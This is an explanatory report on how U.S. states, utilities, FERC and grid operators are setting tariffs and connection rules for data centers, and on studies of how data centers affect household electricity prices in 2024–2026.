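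Pennsylvania may soon have a standard tariff for large customers. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026) describes a model tariff that the state regulator's staff proposed for customers of at least 50 MW, or 100 MW across several sites. The tariff would have an 80% minimum demand charge but a contract of only five years. Customers that accept interruptible service could get a lower minimum.

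The Pennsylvania staff proposal would also write yearly contributions to a hardship fund into the terms of service. These contributions still concern electricity bills, but they go a step beyond the usual grid-related conditions because they have little to do with the cost or reliability of supplying a data center. In Ohio, several data center companies funded help with electricity bills without a tariff term requiring it.

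Regulators are also studying one another's tariff terms. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's 68-page *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) reviews how other states handle the costs of equipment built for large customers that never arrive.

### Florida's law and Duke's proposal

Florida's legislature specified what tariffs must achieve and left most of the numbers to the utilities and their regulator. Senate Bill 484, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed on May 7, 2026, requires tariffs to "reasonably ensure" that each large customer pays its own full cost of service. That cost includes the connection, new transmission, and new power plants, according to the parties' filings in the Florida Public Service Commission's *Prehearing Order* (2026). Other customers must not bear the risk that a large customer fails to pay.

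The law also covers interrupting service to large customers to keep the grid stable, and it gave utilities until October 1, 2026, to file their tariffs, according to FSU College of Law's *Who Pays for the Grid?*.

Duke Energy Florida was the first investor-owned utility to file. Duke Energy Florida's *Petition For Limited Proceeding to Approve Large Load Tariff* (2026) reached the commission on April 22, 15 days before the governor signed the law. Duke proposed these terms for customers of 50 MW or more:

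- a 20-year contract
- minimum payments based on 75% to 85% of contract capacity
- payment in advance of the full estimated cost of extending service to the site
- two years' notice before leaving, plus an exit payment
- a letter of credit, cash or a parent company's guarantee, in an amount that depends on the customer's credit

Duke proposed that large loads pay an existing business rate until it presented a new one, no later than the first quarter of 2027. The Office of Public Counsel, which represents Florida's utility customers, said this failed the law's most basic requirement. The advocacy group Florida Rising added that, according to Duke's last analysis, customers on the existing rate already pay less than it costs to serve them. If so, adding a data center to that class would increase the shortfall that households and small businesses have to cover.

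Duke's main defense was that a 2024 settlement prevents its rates from rising before 2028. At the August hearing, its lawyer told the commission that shareholders would bear any data center costs until then, Utility Dive reported. A commission staff lawyer pointed to the settlement's exception for costs that result directly from new government requirements. Duke's witness knew of the exception but was unsure what would trigger it.

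Even if the freeze holds, it protects customers for less than two years of a 20-year contract. Few data centers that signed in 2026 would be drawing much power by the end of 2027. The protections that apply afterward matter more, and the opponents found two weaknesses in them.

The advance payment covers the cost of extending service but not the cost of new power plants, and the Public Counsel says Duke conceded this. The statute requires large customers to bear the cost of new power plants, among other costs. Duke would have to recover that cost through monthly bills, which a customer that left early would stop paying.

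The other weakness is Duke's exit fee. A customer that left after taking service would owe three years of minimum bills, plus the remaining book value of the equipment that connected it, less certain refunds. If it left after five years, its contract would have 15 years of minimum bills remaining, and the fee would cover three of them. AEP Ohio also charges three years of minimum bills, but lets a customer leave only once three years remain on its contract. Florida Rising says that the security Duke would require from customers would guarantee only 10% of the exit fee.

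The Public Counsel also objected that Duke could relax the protections when negotiating with an individual customer, without outside review unless Duke chose to seek it. A published tariff protects other customers much less if the utility can sign a more generous contract in private.

Industrial customers took different sides. The steelmaker Nucor supported Duke's proposal. The Florida Industrial Power Users Group warned against harming existing large customers in a rush to deal with data centers.

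Duke's existing rates reflect the average cost of all its equipment, while a separate rate for large loads would reflect only the new equipment built for them. Steve Wishart, an expert witness for Duke, said data centers prefer the average rate because it seems fair, even though it "definitely" costs them more in the long run. A charge for specific equipment falls as the utility depreciates that equipment, while the average rate keeps taking in new investment. If he is right, Florida's insistence on a separate rate might cost data centers more at first and less later.

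On July 28, the Florida Public Service Commission denied the opponents' request to dismiss the petition (*Order Denying Office of Public Counsel's and Florida Rising, Inc.'s Joint Motion*, 2026). The case will also matter to Florida's other utilities. Public Counsel Walt Trierweiler told the Miami Herald he hoped it would produce "a template for what does meet the requirements".

### A federal utility and a customer write their own terms

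The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned power company that supplies Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. Its board sets its rates, so it could adopt a large-load tariff without a state commission's approval. In November 2026 it announced a $1.7 billion data center deal under that tariff, according to *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026).

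The deal shows that at least one large customer was willing to sign. How well it protects other customers depends on how much TVA spends to supply the data center and who pays if the data center closes early. Those costs could be large, since TVA is planning 1.5 GW of new gas-fired capacity and has a permit for a small nuclear reactor that it has not decided to build.

In May 2026, Microsoft, itself a utility customer, asked Nevada's utility commission to adopt what it called a Ratepayer Protection Tariff. Under the proposal, large customers would pay for infrastructure built specifically for their projects and keep paying standard charges for the wider grid, according to Wilden (2026), in *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*.

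Microsoft had good reason to make the first offer. It had fought AEP Ohio's tariff for more than a year and lost, and whoever drafts a tariff defines its categories. The important distinction here is between equipment built for one project and equipment that everyone shares. A short line to a single campus is easy to classify, but a new high-voltage line that a utility needs sooner because of five campuses is much harder. If that line counts as part of the wider grid, households help pay for it.

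Even if everyone acted in good faith, it would be hard to work out who caused each grid cost. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains why in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026). A substation upgraded for a data center may benefit its neighbors, now or later. A line with spare capacity today may have none in ten years because a data center used it. Grid operators therefore often spread such costs over all users.

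### The White House pledge

In March 2026, the White House published a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Its goal is for data centers to cover all the costs they impose, without making power more expensive or less reliable for anyone else. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that seven major technology companies signed it.

The pledge does not appear to be binding. Borenstein looked for its terms and found nothing more detailed than the press release. A utility commission cannot tell from a promise this general how much to collect, over how many years, or what to do if a company falls short. The promise can become enforceable when a company signs a contract under a tariff, or when a state puts the same goal into law, as Florida did.

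The pledge may still help regulators, because a company that has publicly promised to cover all its costs will find it awkward to tell a commission that an 85% minimum charge is too high. But as with the Ohio contracts, the companies' signatures are poor evidence that they would accept costlier conditions.

### What happened to bills through 2024

Watten and colleagues tried to measure whether data centers had raised household electricity prices and found that the centers had lowered them slightly. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, the industry institute that helped run the London trial.

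States that added more data centers tended to have smaller price increases, but a simple comparison cannot show whether data centers were the cause, because developers may have chosen states where they expected power to stay cheap. The study therefore needed a factor that affected where data centers went but had no other connection to electricity prices, and it used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947.

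The study used planned highway length to predict each state's data center capacity, after allowing for population and economic output, because fiber-optic cables usually follow highways and data centers locate near the cables. It then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had lower residential prices. The data cover the contiguous United States from 2015 to 2024, when data centers added 21.3 GW of capacity.

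For the whole period, the estimate implies that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 2.4%, with a plausible range of 1% to 8%. The paper reports 3.5% because it treats a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the reduction was about 1.2%. On a $150 monthly bill, the reductions equal $3.60 for the whole period and $1.80 for 2019 to 2024.

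More customers can mean a smaller share of the fixed costs for each, as in Kahrl and Frick's transmission example. Watten and colleagues expect a long-lasting increase in demand to reduce average prices only if the running cost of the next power plant, plus the price of ensuring enough capacity, is lower than the average cost customers already pay.

The evidence against a large price increase is stronger than the evidence for a decrease. Without the highway data, comparisons over time within each state showed almost no effect. The highway method was meant to remove the bias from developers choosing states with cheap electricity, which makes data centers' effect on prices look more favorable than it is. Removing that bias should have reduced the apparent benefit, but the estimate was about ten times as large with the highway data.

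Utilities that connect customers quickly may also have higher costs, which would hide part of the benefit in a simple comparison, though the study offers this explanation only as speculation. Highway length may instead reflect something else that affects power prices, such as a state's area or its industries.

Planned highway length never changes, so the study had to compare each state with others in its region. It treats Texas, California, Florida and New York each as a separate region, so they have no other states to be compared with. Readers can therefore infer very little about Texas from the main estimate.

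Most importantly, a comparison between states can miss a price increase that they share. If data centers in Virginia raise wholesale prices by the same amount in Virginia, Maryland and Pennsylvania, the price differences between the three states stay the same. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states, but the test used highway length to predict data centers there, and it predicted them so poorly that the test was almost uninformative.

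### Why paying for the wires is not enough

In a wholesale power market, every plant that runs generally receives the offer price of the most expensive plant needed at that moment. A new customer can therefore raise the price of power for existing customers.

In a hypothetical example, existing customers in a region use 50,000 MWh during a busy hour, and the last plant needed to supply them has an offer price of $30 per MWh, so they pay $1.5 million. Data centers then add 1,000 MWh of demand, which requires another plant with an offer price of $33 per MWh.

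| In one busy hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | $30 | $33 |
| Data centers pay | $0 | $33,000 |
| Existing customers pay | $1,500,000 | $1,650,000 |

The data centers have paid in full for the power they used, but everyone else pays $150,000 more. The money goes to the owners of power plants, most of which are producing exactly as much as before.

Large-load tariffs protect the utility's spending on equipment but have little effect on the wholesale price, which would still be $33 per MWh even if that protection were perfect. To fully compensate the other customers, the data centers would have to pay a surcharge of $150 per MWh on top of the wholesale price.

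Borenstein points out that such a surcharge would be unusual. Nobody asks gas exporters to compensate American households for higher gas prices, or electric car owners to compensate them for higher electricity prices. Economists usually regard such price increases as a transfer from buyers to sellers that also encourages companies to build more supply. He concedes that the speed and size of AI demand might justify an exception.

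The effect depends on how a state gets its power. Where a utility owns most of its plants and charges customers the cost of those plants, as in Florida, a higher market price matters less. The utility may instead build expensive new plants and spread the cost over all its customers. A state tariff can address this risk, which is why the treatment of generation was so important in the Duke case. In Ohio and most of Texas, where customers' suppliers buy power in a market, the tariff for the wires does not change the market price.

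### A model of Texas in 2030

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated both effects for Texas in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*. They assumed that developers would complete all 371 data center projects announced in the state, for a total of 38.9 GW by 2030, of which about 8 GW was already operating.

The model puts each project at its reported location and finds the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines that would serve them. It then calculates wholesale prices at three-hour intervals from May through October. A second model, of an artificial grid that resembles the Texas one, identifies lines that the data centers would overload if another line failed and estimates the cost of strengthening them. The study divides that cost among customers according to their electricity use at the four summer peaks.

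With 2023's weather, the average wholesale price rose by 43%, from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh. Households paid 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, and 68% of the increase came from wholesale prices. For a household using 1,000 kWh a month, this adds $16.40 a month to the bill over the summer half of the year, of which $11.24 comes from wholesale prices and $5.20 from transmission.

| Cents per kWh, with 2023 weather | Wholesale | Transmission | Total |
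|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| Data centers pay no share of the new transmission | 1.12 | 0.75 | 1.87 |
| New gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

If the data centers paid for all of the new transmission, the main figure would fall only to 1.12 cents. Allowing gas plants beside the data centers lowers it more, because less electricity then has to cross crowded lines. Ireland's rule that each data center must bring a power plant affects this congestion, but an Ohio-style tariff does not.

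The exact split between the two causes is uncertain. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather. When Zhou and colleagues added ERCOT's rule for raising prices as reserves run low, the wholesale part dropped to 0.81 cents with 2023's weather and rose to 2.34–2.89 cents with the other four years'. Wholesale prices were the larger cause in every weather year, but the two causes were about equal when the data centers had gas plants beside them.

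The assumption that every announced project will be built is doubtful, given how many requests disappeared from AEP Ohio's queue. But with a quarter of the load, wholesale prices still rose by 0.67 cents, 60% of the increase in the main case. This is because, in the model, prices have to rise enough to pay for new plants once the grid needs any.

Households might not feel the increase immediately, because many Texans buy electricity at a fixed price and their retailer covers the higher cost until the contract ends. Zhou and colleagues also stress that they are not forecasting bills. They left out winter, on-site generation and any reduction in demand that data centers could make.

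### Why the estimates differ

Watten and colleagues studied a past period when grids mostly had spare capacity, while Zhou and colleagues simulated a future in which Texas has to build a great deal. In a third study, Brattle and the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit organization of grid specialists, modeled one very large customer under dozens of sets of conditions. Depending on those conditions, the customer's effect on other customers' rates ranged from a decrease of about 6% to an increase of about 9%, according to Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*.

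| | Watten and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Brattle and ESIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Contiguous US, 2015–2024 | Texas, summer 2030 | Four US power markets |
| Method | Comparison of states | Simulation of a grid and market | Simulation of many scenarios |
| Data centers | 21.3 GW added | 38.9 GW in total | One very large customer |
| Effect on others | About 2.4% lower prices per doubling | 1.64 cents per kWh more | 6% lower to 9% higher rates |

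According to Roberts, the result in the Brattle model depended on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the customer arrived as promised, and what the rules required it to pay. An earlier ESIG paper, *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, gives the general rule that rates tend to fall if a new customer brings in more revenue than it adds in cost.

The two findings can both be right. Watten and colleagues accept that their result could reverse, citing a backlog of gas turbine orders, transformer shortages and the risk that utilities build for demand that never comes. The Texas scenario would also add nearly 31 GW in one state, about one and a half times as much as the whole country added in the ten years they studied.

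The methods also count different things. The Texas figure of 1.64 cents is the sum of two new costs. It leaves out the share of the existing network's cost that data centers would take over from households, which Watten and colleagues think is the most likely source of the savings they found, so it probably overstates the net effect on a household. The comparison of states can understate the effect, because it can miss a rise in wholesale prices across a whole region.

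Prices since 2024 suggest conditions have changed. The average residential price rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. PJM's payments to keep enough power plants available also rose by a record amount for 2025–26, and Zhou and colleagues cite research that found data centers were the main cause. The higher payments began too late to affect the data Watten and colleagues used. But utilities were also replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, so the overall rise in bills does not show how much data centers contributed.

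### What tariffs have been shown to do

None of the three studies compares bills before and after a utility adopted a large-load tariff. AEP Ohio's tariff took effect in the summer of 2025, after the last year in Watten and colleagues' data, and many others are newer. The best estimates of the tariffs' effects therefore come from models.

Tariffs are best suited to preventing the failure in which a utility builds for a data center that never arrives. Dominion Energy's new tariff in Virginia reduces the net cost left in that case by about 86% compared with its old one, according to the consulting firm E3 (2026). E3's paper carries the name of the data center company CloudHQ, which has an interest in showing that existing protections are enough, but the direction of the result is still plausible.

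If the unprotected loss were $100 million, for example, an 86% reduction would leave other customers to pay $14 million. The estimate covers losses from an expected customer that never arrives, but not increases in regional power prices caused by a data center that opens on time and pays every bill.

E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates and the Role of Data Centers* (2026), a broader report written with funding from the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, found no systematic shifting of costs to other customers so far. But it called stronger tariffs across the country "vital" to protecting them. The argument over whether data centers should face such terms is largely over, since even a report funded by the industry recommends them. The remaining disputes are about who pays for new power plants and shared lines, and whether anyone should compensate other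 customers for higher wholesale prices.

Reducing those prices requires more supply or less demand at the busiest times. Borenstein considers proposals for data centers to bring their own new capacity promising but complicated, partly because extra demand has only a small effect on prices in most hours. Requiring data centers to cut demand during the few busiest hours could help, and the trials in Phoenix and London suggest that many operators could comply for a few hours at a time. Nobody has yet shown how much either requirement would lower household bills.

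## Federal regulators and the question of who sets the terms, 2024–2026

Since 2024, FERC has had to decide how much authority it has over connecting large loads to the grid. It has claimed jurisdiction over the engineering studies and transmission charges and left the terms of retail supply to the states. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked it to oversee the connections themselves, but it has so far avoided doing so.

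### The Susquehanna decision

The dispute began with the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In June 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve a change to the plant's connection agreement that would let the plant supply more power directly to a data center beside it.

Exelon and AEP, which own utilities in PJM's region, objected at once. They argued, according to Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan*, that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying for it, and that if it kept other PJM plants as backup, it was relying on PJM in practice. They added that the region would lose a plant that had been serving everyone, and that replacing it would take years.

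FERC rejected the agreement in November 2024 but did not rule out approving a better-supported one. According to the reasoning quoted by Energy Central, the arrangement "may make sense", but "on this record that claim simply has not been proven". Developers still did not know what terms FERC would approve.

### Three new services for data centers beside power plants

On February 20, 2025, FERC opened a case about PJM's lack of clear co-location rules and combined it with a complaint against PJM from the power company Constellation. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), dated December 18, granted part of the complaint and found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable.

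FERC identified three faults in PJM's tariff. The tariff did not make clear what terms applied to a power plant serving a co-located data center, or to whoever bought transmission for the data center. It also offered no service for a data center willing to limit how much power it took from the grid. And its rules for customers with their own generation no longer worked. According to Mondaq, those rules dated from a time of small installations such as rooftop solar, and FERC worried that large data centers would rely on the grid when the generators beside them had problems.

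FERC kept ordinary network service as an option and told PJM to create three more. The utility that supplies the data center normally buys the service.

| New service | How much the data center can draw | When PJM can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim network service | Its full request | When the lines lack room, until the upgrades for firm service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts | Not in normal operation |
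| Non-firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts | When the lines lack room, or in an emergency |

Suppose a data center needs 500 MW and the plant next door normally supplies 400 MW of it. The data center's utility could buy 100 MW of firm contract demand, and PJM would plan its lines for 100 MW instead of 500. If the plant failed, the data center would have to cut 400 MW or run its own generators. It would also need equipment to keep its grid use within the 100 MW limit. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that such a customer might avoid expensive upgrades and long delays. Non-firm contract demand costs even less because it carries no charge for generating capacity.

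These services address part of the Susquehanna objection, since the data center's utility now pays for the grid capacity it reserves. They do not replace the output that other customers lose. FERC told PJM to report separately on that problem, including ways to connect new power plants faster. On June 18, 2026, FERC largely upheld the December order, according to National Law Review, and set some of the rates and terms for the new services.

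### The Energy Secretary's proposal

While the PJM case was pending, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a much broader proposal on connecting loads above 20 MW to interstate transmission. That threshold is lower than AEP Ohio's 25 MW or Texas's 75 MW. The proposal, dated October 23, 2025, was an advance notice, which asks questions before an agency drafts a rule.

Wright wanted standard procedures and contracts across the country. FERC invited comments on whether data centers that agreed to curtailment should get their studies sooner, perhaps within 60 days. It also asked whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and whether they should be repaid over time.

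The Energy Department said the plan would not infringe on state authority over retail sales or the siting of power plants. White & Case reports that state regulators opposed it anyway because it might extend federal jurisdiction into areas they regulate. They also had a practical reason to worry, since a developer with a federal route to a connection might have less need to accept a state's terms.

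But some state leaders wanted help with costs that cross state lines. On January 16, 2026, the governors of all 13 PJM states met White House officials and jointly called on PJM to hold an auction for new power plants. They wanted PJM to charge the cost to the electricity suppliers of new data centers that had neither obtained their own new capacity nor agreed to curtailment.

### Six orders instead of a national rule

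FERC responded to Wright on June 18, 2026, with separate show-cause orders to PJM, SPP and the grid operators of the Midwest, California, New York and New England. In each order, FERC preliminarily found that the operator's tariff appeared unjust and gave the operator 60 days to defend it or explain what changes would fix it. The orders themselves do not change any tariff (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

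An operator could also propose its own revisions, which FERC strongly encouraged, and ask for up to 90 extra days to prepare them. This is the easier route for both sides. FERC can accept an operator's proposal if it is just and reasonable, but it has to find that the existing terms are not just and reasonable before it can impose its own.

Separate orders let FERC consider how much each operator had already done, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). SPP, for example, already had a fast study process and a non-firm service. FERC was less satisfied with PJM, which had not proposed tariff changes for large loads away from power plants, although both Wright and FERC had invited them. A national connection rule would also have forced FERC to decide whether it can regulate how retail customers connect to the grid. Its authority over transmission tariffs is much better established, which probably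 made the narrower orders more attractive.

A drawback of this choice is that the orders do not bind utilities outside the six regions, though FERC can still write a national rule. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the orders as stopping short of the administration's wishes while keeping the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

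### What FERC asked of PJM

PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial site of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. PJM had to propose rules on the following subjects or explain why its tariff was acceptable without them:

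- **Applications and studies:** a non-refundable fee, financial commitments or project milestones that become more demanding at each stage, and results within 60 to 90 days
- **Operation:** hourly demand forecasts, live data, limits on how fast demand can change, and equipment that lets PJM disconnect a site remotely to protect the grid
- **Costs:** a public, searchable list of the upgrades that large loads require, and a standard agreement guaranteeing minimum payments
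- **Flexible demand:** the three co-location services, extended to data centers that are not beside a power plant
- **Nearby generation:** a connection process for power plants that serve a large load at the same site or close by, for example within two substations

Applicants would also have to disclose similar requests pending for the same customer. FERC cited a Texas proposal as a model, but FERC's wording has no "in this state" limit. The disclosure could therefore be more useful for identifying a data center that appears in several states' forecasts.

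Another possible requirement is that engineers consider options such as higher-capacity wires, or devices that steer power away from crowded lines, when solving the problems they find. These can add capacity in one to three years, and an engineer who preferred a traditional upgrade would have to explain why. FERC did not require anyone to choose the newer equipment.

All of these terms concern the grid. FERC asked how a data center's electricity demand behaves, but not what models its operator trains or how the operator protects them.

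### Costs that cross utility boundaries

The minimum-payment agreement addresses a gap that appeared in Ohio, where municipal utilities and cooperatives feared they would get no share of the exit fees data centers pay.

In Kahrl and Frick's transmission example, upgrades for a planned 500 MW data center add $20 million a year to the $300 million that customers with a combined peak of 5,000 MW already pay. Suppose a cooperative accounts for 500 MW of that peak.

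| Illustrative case | Cooperative pays per year |
|---|---|
| Before the upgrades | $30.0 million |
| Data center arrives and uses 500 MW | $29.1 million |
| Data center never arrives | $32.0 million |

A state tariff can require a data center to pay its utility even when it isn't operating. This helps a cooperative that shares transmission costs with that utility only if the utility counts the payment toward those shared costs. Under FERC's proposed agreement, whoever buys transmission for the data center would guarantee a minimum contribution, normally based on the megawatts requested, and back it with security. FERC expects the transmission owner to credit these payments against the total it collects from all transmission customers.

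The obligation would usually fall on the utility, which could count collateral the data center has already posted under its retail contract. The utility would still need state-approved terms to recover the money from the data center, so the federal agreement works best alongside a state tariff.

Some transmission owners already sign agreements directly with data centers, and these can require substantial financial security. But Commissioner Judy Chang warned that individually negotiated deals may not protect other customers well enough, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

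A minimum payment does much less to address the cost of a data center that arrives on time. Consumer advocates from five states said the PJM order failed to address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). PJM divides half the cost of major regional projects by each area's share of peak demand, and the other half by how much each area uses the new equipment. For a $1 billion line, an area with 10% of peak demand pays $50 million even if it never uses the line.

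Buckeye, an Ohio power supplier, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion Energy's area, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. FERC said it did not intend to change the regional formula. It said it would give state regulators better information about the local upgrades that large loads require, so they can decide how to divide the cost of those upgrades among retail customers.

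### Where FERC drew the line

FERC spent several pages of the PJM order on the division of authority. Its position was:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| How to study a large load's effect on interstate transmission | FERC |
| What utilities pay for interstate transmission | FERC |
| How power plants connect to interstate transmission | FERC |
| How a utility divides transmission costs among its retail customers | States |
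| The terms on which a data center buys power at retail | States |
| Which companies may sell it that power | States |
| Where a data center can be built | States |
| What mix of power plants a state has | States |
| Other aspects of connecting a large load | Left open |

The last row includes much of what Wright had asked FERC to take over. FERC said it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction there "at this time". A later commission could still claim that jurisdiction, and the states would probably challenge the claim in court.

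### PJM's plan to cut off some data centers first

In January 2026, PJM's board decided to connect new large loads even when the region lacked enough power plants to serve them, and to manage the shortage by curtailing some of them early. The region's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission, RTO Insider reports. FERC rejected the monitor's complaint in early 2026 because it did not meet procedural requirements, but acknowledged that it raised "very important issues", according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether PJM may refuse a large load.

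PJM's plan would have let data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). On October 9, FERC accepted two small parts of the plan and rejected the rest. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

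FERC had approved SPP's interruptible service only four months earlier. The difference may be that SPP's customers choose a lower grade of transmission service while they arrange firm supply. PJM's plan instead made curtailment depend on whether a data center had brought new generation, and states control both retail service and the mix of power plants.

The ruling leaves much of the power to decide which data centers lose supply first with individual states, even though the shortage is regional. A state that made its own data centers cut demand would help protect customers across PJM's region but bear most of the risk of losing investment. Each state therefore has good reason to wait for its neighbors to act first.

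In late September, PJM also postponed an emergency purchase of generating capacity after FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about who would pay, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). The Energy Department then urged continuous tracking of whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that the customers responsible for new power plants could be charged for them. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes the department's filing as rare.

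### The operators' proposals

In November 2026, five grid operators filed tariff changes, which *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) presents as separate approaches to connecting large loads. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

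PJM's review would take about four times as long as the 90-day limit FERC suggested for studying a large load. There is a reasonable case for a combined study, because a power plant close to a data center can reduce the need for new lines. But a developer with no plant to propose might wait much longer for an answer than FERC wanted.

### Duke Energy Carolinas

Duke Energy Carolinas is not part of any of the six regional grids, so the June orders did not apply to it. It proposed its own transmission terms to protect customers from the cost of connecting large loads, and FERC approved them on October 9, the same day the commission rejected most of PJM's plan.

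Commissioner David Rosner called Duke's terms "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" but said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and that FERC might need to do more, according to *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* (Howland, 2026). By then, utilities in 36 states had adopted or proposed large-load terms, but many of those terms deal with retail bills and cannot fully protect wholesale customers such as the Ohio cooperatives. Outside the six regions, FERC depends on utilities to offer better terms voluntarily unless it opens new cases or writes a national rule.

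### How much room the states have left

FERC has limited the states' authority much less than Wright's proposal might have. States can still approve minimum demand charges, collateral requirements and exit fees, and decide where data centers may be built. They cannot set their own rules for studying effects on interstate transmission, because FERC claims "exclusive authority" over those studies. FERC also expects to receive any agreement in which a data center guarantees payments toward a transmission owner's regulated costs, even if state law requires the agreement. It said this expectation should not interfere with state measures such as large-load tariffs.

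Most of Texas is outside this arrangement. Wholesale sales within ERCOT's region do not count as interstate commerce under the Federal Power Act, and none of the six orders went to ERCOT.

The federal aim of connecting large loads faster may weaken state leverage more than the legal boundary does. FERC quoted its chairman, Laura Swett, as saying the December co-location order would "help release the bottleneck of large load investments". In April 2026, FERC agreed with Wright that large loads needed to connect in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner".

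Speeding up studies alone would leave most of the wait. At American Transmission Company, cutting planning and studies to two or three months would save between 3 and 16 months, but any line extension would still take at least 18 months. Interim service could save far more time, because a data center could start operating before the upgrades were finished.

Even then, the data center would need a retail supplier, so a state could still attach conditions to that supply for purposes its regulator may lawfully pursue. But if waits for grid connection get shorter in neighboring states, a developer that dislikes one state's terms will lose less time by building elsewhere.

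## The Texas connection pause and audit, June to December 2026

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT that no data center project could advance toward a grid connection until they had audited it. He wanted information about the projects' electricity, and also about their subsidies, water use, owners and effects on neighbors. The order is the fullest American test so far of using an interconnection queue to obtain things that have little to do with the grid.

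Developers had strong reasons to cooperate with the part of the audit that checked whether they were ready to build. The penalty for ignoring questions about water or noise was much weaker, and by early December almost no developer had agreed to make its answers public.

### Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study

ERCOT used to study each large load separately. More than 1,800 projects eventually overwhelmed that process, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). On June 18, the commission approved a replacement in which ERCOT studies qualifying projects of 75 MW or more together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first American grid operator to assess large loads this way.

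Suppose three 400 MW data centers want to connect where the lines can carry only another 600 MW. Under the old approach, ERCOT would study them one by one, and a change to the first project could mean redoing the other two studies. In a joint study, it can divide the 600 MW among all three and plan a single set of upgrades. Each developer gets yearly megawatt limits and an estimate of the financial security it must provide for the upgrades its project needs, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026).

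ERCOT first has to decide which projects belong in the study and how to treat them. Its rules have three classifications:

| Classification | Which projects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | Those already running, through earlier studies, or well advanced | ERCOT counts them in its forecasts, and they can go on to the last stability check |
| Studied load | Less advanced projects that meet the entry requirements | ERCOT allocates each one a number of megawatts per year |
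| Does not qualify | Those that miss a requirement | They wait for a later study |

Developers had to submit their evidence in July. In an August presentation to the commission, ERCOT (2026) reported 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules. It planned to consider only 11 of them and did not intend to pursue another 21, which concerned a required engineering study. Developers also had to supply a computer model of how their facility would behave on the grid. ERCOT had reviewed 290 models and found about 18% acceptable at first. Developers had 24 days to fix a faulty model or they could be removed from the batch.

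Losing a place in Batch Zero could be expensive, since ERCOT did not expect to open applications for the next batch until summer 2027.

### What the governor demanded

Abbott issued his order on August 3, amid a public backlash against data centers and four days before ERCOT was due to tell utilities how it had classified their projects. He cited 474 GW of connection requests, about 90% of them for data centers, and said growth on this scale could endanger the grid.

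The order built on a directive he had issued on June 10. As Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) sets out, the commission and ERCOT had to obtain five kinds of information from each project:

- public subsidies, including state and local tax breaks and grants that the project has received or expects
- power, including annual and peak consumption, on-site generation and other ways of reducing demand on the grid
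- water, including annual and peak consumption, sources of supply and the type of cooling
- community impact, including measures to limit noise, light and traffic and to coordinate with emergency services
- ownership and controlling interests

Only the questions about power plainly concern the grid. Ownership information might help ERCOT find duplicate applications, but tax breaks and cooling-fan noise have no effect on grid reliability.

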